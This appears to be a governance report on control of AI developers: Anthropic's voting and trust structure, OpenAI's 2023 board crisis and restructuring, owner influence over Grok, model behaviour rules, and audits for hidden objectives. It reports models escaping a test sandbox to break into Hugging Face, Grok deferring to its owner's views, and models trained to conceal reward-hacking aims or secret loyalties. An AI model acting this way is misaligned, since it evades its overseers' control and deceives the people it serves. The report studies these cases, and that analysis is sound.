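The founders' voting share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their group for 90 days. Until then, each departure can reduce the number of people who control it. A majority is four people in a group of seven, three in a group of five, and two in a group of three. If four founders left and nobody replaced them, two people could control 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

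Dina reports that the founders can also name successors confidentially, in ranked order. This could keep the group from shrinking, but it could also mean that outsiders don't know who will next help control the vote. That is unusual for a listed company, whose investors can normally look up who holds large blocks of votes.

Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies used to adopt such staggered boards to resist takeovers, because a hostile buyer could replace only some of the directors each year. Most large American companies have since switched to electing the whole board annually, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic would instead be adopting a staggered board just as its ordinary shareholders gained some influence.

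The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The current trustees' backgrounds partly support that comparison. They have considerable experience in public health, economics, national security and science, but none made a career in AI research. They could hire experts, though the experts would still need access to the company's models and records.

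### Founder control at other companies

Many technology companies have shares with unequal votes. A company with a dual-class structure sells one kind of share to the public and reserves another, with more votes, for insiders. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

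At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders hold shares with ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote or none. Elon Musk kept most of the votes at SpaceX, which now includes xAI, through years of outside investment before the company went public in June 2026. The percentages for these three companies are approximate. Those for Meta and Alphabet come from company filings up to 2025, and SpaceX's comes from filings the company made with the US communications regulator before it absorbed xAI and went public.

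| Company | Who holds the founder votes | Share of general votes | Fewest people who can elect a board majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61 per cent | One |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half | Two |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Close to 80 per cent before the listing | One |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, by majority | 50.1 per cent | Three trustees, if a simple majority decides |

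Zuckerberg could replace most of Meta's directors if they tried to dismiss him. They can still ask questions, resign or go public, but the person they supervise can remove them. At Alphabet, Page and Brin would have to agree to replace directors, because neither has a majority of the votes alone. Anthropic's founders cannot replace the directors whom the trust elects. OpenAI also separates managing the company from appointing its directors, which a nonprofit foundation does.

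Anthropic's founders have one advantage over Zuckerberg, which is that their voting power stays the same however much stock they sell or give away and however many new shares the company issues. His falls if he parts with enough of his shares. Neither the founders' control of Anthropic nor the trustees' depends on owning stock, whereas control of Meta is at least loosely tied to ownership.

### Protection from investors and protection from correction

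The extra votes were new. In August 2026, people familiar with the plan described it as a way to insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the following month the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change.

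There is a serious case for it. If Anthropic finds that its best model is dangerous and holds it back, it loses revenue and perhaps customers. Investors who wanted faster growth might respond by electing directors who would release it. With one vote per share, Amazon and Google would also be among the largest voters, and Google makes a competing model. The present structure removes both risks. Ritter's data suggest that investors need not suffer for it, since technology companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. (Founders with the best prospects may simply find it easiest to obtain such terms.)

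But leaders with enough votes to reject bad advice can also reject good advice. A group of shareholders might propose that Anthropic publish a list of everyone who can retrain its models or remove their safeguards. Four founders could defeat the proposal even if every other Class A holder supported it. The trustees could ask their directors to pursue the idea, but that would depend on whether the trustees supported it.

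The defence also assumes that investors are in more of a hurry than the founders. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it fails. He also takes it to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. Founders who believe they must keep up with their rivals can be in a hurry without pressure from shareholders.

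Votes are not the only source of pressure on the company. Anthropic has promised to pay about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment and has offered to lend it money for the rent. Rijo found that Google could make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets. Zinner rightly points out that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, bills of this size give a developer a strong reason to release products quickly, and neither the founders' share nor the trust removes that reason.

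The trust is therefore the most important part of the structure for anyone outside the company, because it lets a few people with no financial stake replace the leadership if they learn of a problem in time and are willing to act. Without it, Anthropic's founders would be about as secure as Zuckerberg is at Meta, though they would have to agree among themselves.

### From share votes to a running model

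Share votes determine who sits on the board. The directors supervise the executives, and executives and staff decide how to train Claude, who may use it and which requests it refuses. Popular AI traces this chain and warns against attributing a particular refusal or filter to the trustees. The founders' 50.1 per cent also does not mean that four of them must approve an order to change the model. An engineer with the right access could change it without owning any shares, and the founders' vote does not itself give them that access.

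In the earlier example, an executive wants a model to favour one election candidate. Shareholders would not vote on that instruction, and the trust has no right to approve it. Directors might hear of it through the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both directors from the trust. They could then press for the executive's dismissal and an order to undo the change. But if the executive made the change alone and hid it, a committee that meets only from time to time might never find out.

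## OpenAI's board: what happened when a formal check was used

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which they alone had the legal authority to do. He was reinstated within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Outsiders have known much more about the episode since the 2026 trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls its rival xAI.

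### Four votes out of six

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board controlled that company. Investors and employees could share in the profits but could not vote for directors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. The directors chose their own successors, and their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can.

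The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair and company president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outsiders. Sutskever and the three outsiders cast the four votes needed for a majority. Three other directors had left earlier in the year and had not been replaced, and a board of nine would have needed five votes. The empty seats therefore made Altman easier to dismiss, whereas the empty seat on Anthropic's board in 2026 strengthened its chief executive.

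The directors' evidence came from inside the company. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and, according to the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, sent it only to the independent directors. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time". Murati testified that Altman had misled her about whether a new model needed review by the deployment safety board, an internal group that evaluates risky releases (Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). If she is right, Altman could have bypassed that group without overruling it.

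Toner told the court that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Newsday reports. The public announcement at the time, quoted in DW's *Sam Altman* (2023), said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example.

### The days that followed

The directors announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November and made Murati interim chief executive. They had also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that day. Three more people soon left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Talks to bring Altman back failed over the weekend, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch.

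Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They claimed in the letter that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who came. More than 750 people signed, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so roughly 97 per cent signed. Sutskever also signed.

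Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, who kept his seat; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair; and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman came back without a board seat and accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the investigators had concluded that trust had broken down but that his conduct did not require his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

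Not everyone who signed the letter had confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety (Sarkariforms). Murati also distrusted Altman, but backed his return because she believed the company might fall apart.

Employees were in a similar position to the soldier who has to guess what the other soldiers will do. Anyone who stayed while everyone else left would have worked alone and held shares worth very little. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Once enough people had signed, even someone who agreed with the directors had good reason to sign too.

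### Who could block the decision

Only the directors, not employees or investors, had the formal power to block Altman's dismissal, and any three of the six could have done so by withholding their votes. In practice, the employees also had a veto as a group, though no single employee did. Nadella's offer to hire them at Microsoft made that veto much more powerful. Without that offer, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs separately, and some would surely have hesitated.

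Microsoft's own power had limits. Nadella could make it ruinous for the board to stand by its vote to dismiss Altman, but he could not prevent the vote, and he learned of the dismissal only just before the public did. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and described the directors' conduct as "amateur city".

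The directors still had bargaining power because nobody else could legally remove them, and Altman needed their agreement to come back. That helps explain why D'Angelo stayed, why Altman had to wait for a board seat, and why he accepted an investigation.

Sutskever said in the deposition that there was also talk of merging with Anthropic during the crisis, and that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). A merger might have taken OpenAI's models out of Altman's control. It would also have combined two of the leading developers, so an attempt to limit one executive's power could have made the industry more concentrated.

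### What the founders feared in 2017

Six years earlier, in 2017, OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed a for-profit company to attract researchers and pay for computing power. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted to control the new company, and the others objected (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)).

In September 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, in a message that the litigation between Musk and OpenAI later made public. He warned that the terms under discussion could give Musk absolute control of AGI. The founders had feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might use AGI to become a dictator, and Sutskever thought it would be foolish to give Musk the same opportunity. Musk had said his control would be temporary because the board would grow,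 but Sutskever doubted that Musk would give it up once the company was close to AGI.

In the same message, Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how it related to his political goals.

Musk left the board in 2018. At the trial, Altman testified that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI. He also said Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). As a defendant, Altman had an interest in that account. The 2017 message is better evidence because Sutskever wrote it long before anyone sued, although he too was bargaining over a company he helped to run. The founders left control with a nonprofit board that could dismiss anyone, and Sutskever used that power against Altman in 2023.

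### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, examined the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. After the two attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge, and it completed the restructuring in October 2025.

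OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion (Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)). By the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)).

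The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of that stake. It comes from a special class of stock, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms. The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The agreement adds several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
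- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one other director must sit only on the Foundation's board.
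- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. These commitments give public officials a continuing role that they lacked in November 2023, when no attorney general was involved.

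The main weakness is that almost the same people sit on both boards, so when the Foundation's directors consider removing the company's directors, they are mostly considering removing themselves. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors tried to impose their judgement on the business and failed. Robert Weissman, a consumer advocate, overlooked this attempt when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

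In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that their companies are also OpenAI customers. In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. He joined the safety committee and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second separate director.

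### How the safety committee has used its power

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said nobody at the company had pushed back.

The committee's power to delay a release is easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A delay costs OpenAI some revenue but does not threaten everyone's job, so employees have little reason to revolt. Because the committee can stop a model before release, it is a more practical check than the old board was, provided it hears about a danger in time.

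An incident that summer raised doubts about whether it would. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. On 27 June, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them.

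Nobody has disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. It oversees model development as well as release, so it could have demanded tighter controls on the tests. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff. The campaign opposed the restructuring and is critical of OpenAI's record, but it gives the committee credit for the two delays.

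### Musk's lawsuit and the stock market

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. If Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, had won, a court might have removed Altman, which the directors failed to do in 2023.

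Musk lost his lawsuit on 18 May 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public (2026)). They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune (2026)). Musk said he would appeal. The trial's most useful result for outsiders was the testimony, though it came two and a half years after the events.

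OpenAI has also prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed confidential papers with the US securities regulator in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but said it had not decided when to list. By September, reports suggested it would list in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment rights and the committee's powers will remain in place after a listing.

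Even if they do, investors will have influence without votes. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion (Quartz, 2026), so it depends on investors' willingness to give it more money. If the board alarmed them, OpenAI could quickly run short of computing power. Microsoft has less influence over OpenAI than it did, because in the restructuring it gave up its exclusive right to supply the company's cloud computing (Fortune, 2025).

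### A check on the board, or the end of one?

Altman's supporters can argue that the directors were the ones who needed checking, because four people nearly destroyed a company and would not properly explain why to its staff or its largest investor. The employees fit the definition of a check used here because they were outside that group, found out what it had done and reversed it, although they had no rights under OpenAI's charter.

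The directors' supporters can reply that the employees and Microsoft broke the only body able to dismiss Altman. The current directors have much the same legal power, but they know what happened to the last people who used it. A future board might tolerate a lot of misconduct before taking that risk again.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they have different implications for the future. The employees showed that they could defeat a board, but it is much less certain that they could restrain a chief executive. When OpenAI eliminated its teams for long-term AI safety, about half of Campbell's teammates left instead of taking other jobs there, and the company carried on without them. A walkout is powerful when nearly everybody joins it, as they did in 2023, because the whole company seemed about to collapse. A secret instruction to make a model favour one election candidate would put hardly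 any jobs at risk, and few employees would know about it.

A fuller explanation from the directors might have won over some employees, but Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman in detail and still supported his return. They gave way because they feared OpenAI would not survive without him. That suggests the outcome depended more on the employees' ability to leave than on who was right about Altman. On balance, OpenAI's chief executive became harder to dismiss, and the safety committee's power over releases only partly makes up for that.

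### If AI had been doing most of the work

If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's research and engineering, 750 resignations would have been a much smaller problem. Microsoft would have gained little by hiring the people who left, Murati and Sutskever would have had less reason to fear a collapse, and the directors might well have held out.

The board's ability to replace Altman would have depended on whose orders the AI followed. If it obeyed whoever the board appointed, the directors could have replaced him quickly. If it was loyal to Altman personally, or only he had full access to it, they could have voted him out and still been unable to run the company without him. The data centre operators would also have become more important, since they could have cut off the computing power that either side needed.

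The directors might also have known less if AI had taken over the work of Sutskever and Murati. Altman would have had less need to work closely with either of them, and the board might never have received the 52-page memo.

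## Grok: how far an owner can shape what a model says

A chief executive who wins a fight with the board, as Sam Altman did, still has to get the model to follow their instructions. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the best-documented example of an owner trying to do this. Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes at xAI's parent company, SpaceX, complains publicly about Grok's answers, so outsiders can compare its answers before and after his complaints.

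### Four ways to change an answer

The quickest way for an owner to shape what a model says is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions that users usually can't see. An edit takes minutes to make or undo.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the answers the developer wants. It alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the effect remains when the standing instructions change. A third method is to change how people or AI systems score the model's answers, because training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer can also choose different training data, the text the model first learns from.

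| Method | People it usually takes | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions | One, if nobody enforces a review | The full text, if the developer publishes it |
| Fine-tuning | A few engineers | Only the changed answers |
| Scoring of answers | A few to write the guidelines, up to hundreds to apply them | The guidelines, if a scorer leaks them |
| Training data | A large technical team | Very little beyond general descriptions |

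These numbers are rough, and they fall as AI takes over the work. A developer that uses an AI model to score answers needs hardly anyone to read the guidelines, so far fewer people could leak them.

### The unauthorised changes of 2025

In February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, noticed a new line in Grok's standing instructions directing it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI had left the instructions open for anyone to read. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved at any point.

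For a few hours on 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning. The company admitted that its review process "was circumvented", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and monitor Grok around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to whoever was responsible.

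Both changes suited Musk. The first protected his reputation, and the second concerned South Africa, whose leaders he has accused of pushing for genocide. But nobody has produced evidence that he ordered either one, and xAI's account is believable. Employees who know what an owner wants may act on it without being asked, so an owner could influence a model without giving an order.

If xAI told the truth, a single employee was able to change what Grok said to the public in February, and perhaps in May too. The February change failed because the instructions were public and the line added to them was easy to understand. People could detect the May change from Grok's answers.

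### What happened after Musk complained

The evidence of Musk's own influence is much better for the summer of 2025. In June a user on X objected to an answer in which Grok called right-wing political violence deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI gave Grok new instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI also told it to assume that the media were biased. Fortune (2025) found Grok telling a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

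The New York Times then tested the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Its reporters used Grok's API, the connection for software developers, and repeated the questions with different sets of standing instructions that xAI had used at some point, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Differences between the sets of answers would therefore come mainly from the instructions.

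By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The reporters also asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to choose under the May instructions and named the left under the July ones.

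A smaller example shows how quickly an owner can get a particular answer changed. When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, which is Musk's own view (WBUR, 2025).

According to the public record, Musk objected to an answer in each of these cases, promised a change and got one in the direction he wanted. That's strong evidence that he decided the direction. It doesn't show that he wrote the new instructions or saw them beforehand, and some of those instructions produced results he almost certainly didn't intend.

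On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk said Grok had been too willing to do what users asked. The company removed the instruction about political incorrectness, but by 15 July it had restored a version that included it.

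xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions. That version gave much more neutral answers to the same 41 questions, so most of the slant came from a page or so of text that a single employee could have edited. It could also vanish as easily as it came. Americans who rated the answers of the main models available by late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing of them all, as one of the researchers reports in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*. If they rated answers produced without xAI's instructions, the two findings are compatible.

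### A model that looked up its owner's opinion

Later that July, users of the new Grok 4 found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). He asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched for what Musk had written on the subject, and its visible reasoning included the comment that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". Another user saw Grok look up its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine", according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*.

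The news agency AFP got a similar result when it asked Grok about New York's mayoral election. Grok warned that one candidate's proposals might conflict with "Elon's vision", though it didn't mention Musk in most of AFP's tests (SpaceDaily).

xAI said that nobody had planned this. When someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, noted that xAI had made it, and went to find out what the company or Musk believed. xAI added a line to the standing instructions telling Grok to reason independently of both, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) reports. Willison also thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

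If so, the smallest sufficient group for this deference was zero people. A model may infer whose views to follow from information about who owns it, and an investigator who looked only for an employee who ordered it would find none. Users noticed the deference because Grok displayed its searches.

### The people who score the answers

Musk has also tried to shape Grok's politics through how its answers are scored, a process that far more people see. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former xAI employees in early 2025. xAI called its scorers tutors and gave them ten principles for rating answers, including being unbiased, not moralising and not following popular narratives uncritically. It also told them to watch for "woke ideology".

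The guidelines' examples were more pointed than their principles. The right answer to a user who asked whether racism could affect white people was "a hard yes", and the guidelines marked down a reply about its effects on marginalised groups. Four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one described the product as the "MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, found the job quite normal. The guidelines clearly followed Musk's stated wishes, but the documents don't show which examples he chose.

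The tutors could not veto these guidelines, but hundreds of them had to read the guidelines to apply them, which made it very hard to keep one secret. Some went to a journalist. xAI had about 1,500 people on its data annotation team before it dismissed at least 500 of them in September 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*.

### Grok in 2026

Musk still advertises Grok's politics. In March 2026 he described the new Grok 4.20 as "BASED", internet slang for unafraid of political correctness (Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). But the evidence that he has made the model conservative is mixed. In June the Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen political questions and scored whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT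 and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a model that the right-wing network Gab built on "conservative principles", leaned left 12 times as often as right. Text from the internet and the usual training methods seem to make models lean left, and an owner has to work hard to counteract this.

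A study in October found a much stronger slant. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American midterm races. The researchers asked about each race three times through the API, let the models search the web and told them to name one candidate. Yam News's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers in which it named a major-party candidate (92 per cent), that GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97 per cent), and that each model refused more than 300 times. Grok picked the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

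Grok's choices depended heavily on its searches. Its search results included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and posts on X in 41 per cent. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), when the researchers turned off web search in a trial of 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Without searching, GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was mostly in its weights, whereas Grok's came from what it looked up. Control over a model's sources can therefore matter as much as any of the four methods above.

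One-sided answers are weak evidence that an executive ordered them, even for Grok, whose owner, Musk, has given more than $445 million to support Republican candidates. GPT had an even stronger slant in the other direction, and nobody has shown that an executive at OpenAI asked for it. The study also has limits, because the consumer apps refused the same question and OpenAI said the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

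The researchers also noticed that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (pieces of text) that they had not written and could neither read nor remove. This text might contain political guidance or only directions for using the search tool. Either way, xAI's 2025 promise to publish its prompts did not let these customers see all the text Grok received.

Musk also plans to shape Grok through its training data. In August he told SpaceX's staff that Grok would learn from all the company's internal information, including each employee's work. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) describes the staff as Grok's "parents", whose ideas and beliefs it would inherit. Musk called them some of the best people on Earth (InternetUA's *Маск хоче навчати Grok на думках працівників SpaceX* (2026)). This would spread influence over Grok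 among thousands of people, but Musk heads the company that hires them and can decide which of their work Grok learns from.

Two lawsuits concern what happened when employees objected. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued in June 2026, claiming that the company had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, reports that Kim had worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after the Hitler posts. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that the state had sued Musk personally, along with his companies. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the company ignored warnings from staff. Courts have yet to rule on the allegations in either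 case. If they are true, people inside xAI knew about serious problems but could not get anyone to act.

### Written rules for models

Outsiders can compare a model's conduct with a published behaviour document. For anyone worried about a few people directing a frontier system, the most important passage is the one on whether the model should refuse to help its own developer seize power.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The reasoning is close to Forethought's. The constitution also says Claude should withdraw its help if it has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation.

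Anthropic decides when to amend the constitution. It has said it will keep a current version public, but the January text gives no outside body a right to approve changes. The constitution also covers only the mainline models offered for general use, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. That is a large exception, because an executive planning an abuse would probably want a specialised model.

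OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, with dated versions and a public change log, so readers can see what changed. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and adopted some of their preferences, but it decided which ones. Versions through the end of 2025 forbid using its models for mass surveillance or to weaken people's part in civic life. These red lines are mainly promises about what OpenAI will allow, and they are less direct than Anthropic's instruction to refuse the developer. The Model Spec also ranks OpenAI's own rules above all other instructions a model should follow.

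Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. It puts human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft. It plans to use a revised version from 2027 and will decide what that version contains. The draft's priorities address the danger of a model escaping human control. They offer less protection against an executive who abuses that control, because a perfectly obedient model would obey the executive too.

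### Can't the leaders just rewrite the rules?

Leaders who control training can delete the clause about seizing power and train a new model without it. Anthropic's constitution would not stop this, because it lets Claude decline to take part but tells it not to sabotage or resist the company's legitimate decisions about its training.

The clause would still make an abuse harder in two ways. First, an executive could not ask the existing model for help and would need a new one, which takes time and, for now, other people. Second, if the company publishes every amendment, the executive would have to either change the text publicly, which would alert journalists and regulators, or break it secretly, which would give any employee who found out a clear breach to report. Without a written rule, that employee might have only a feeling that something was wrong.

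A developer could go further and prevent its leaders from changing this clause on their own. For instance, it could require 30 days' public notice and the consent of a safety committee that the chief executive doesn't appoint. The committee could then block changes to the text, but to act as a check on the model, it would also need to be able to find out whether the training had followed the text.

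### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Anthropic tested how well investigators can do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams, who knew neither the aim nor how the model had been trained, to look for anything worrying. The aim was to score highly with the automated system that rated the model's answers, by exploiting quirks the researchers had invented for that system. One supposed quirk was that it gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model did not reveal its aim when asked.

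Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim within three days. They searched the data, probed the model with unusual prompts and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model as a customer would, and it didn't find the aim. One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the exercise suggests that access matters a great deal.

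Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator. It found the answer in 13 per cent of single attempts, and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled the findings of many attempts. Repeated searches may therefore make up for some of the investigator's lack of skill.

*AuditBench* (2026), a larger study, addresses the fear of secret loyalty more directly. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not disclose when asked. The behaviours included secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that generated many varied questions and needed no access to a model's internals, though some tools that used the internals also helped. Success varied greatly between models, and several tools that worked well in isolation did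 little to help the investigator.

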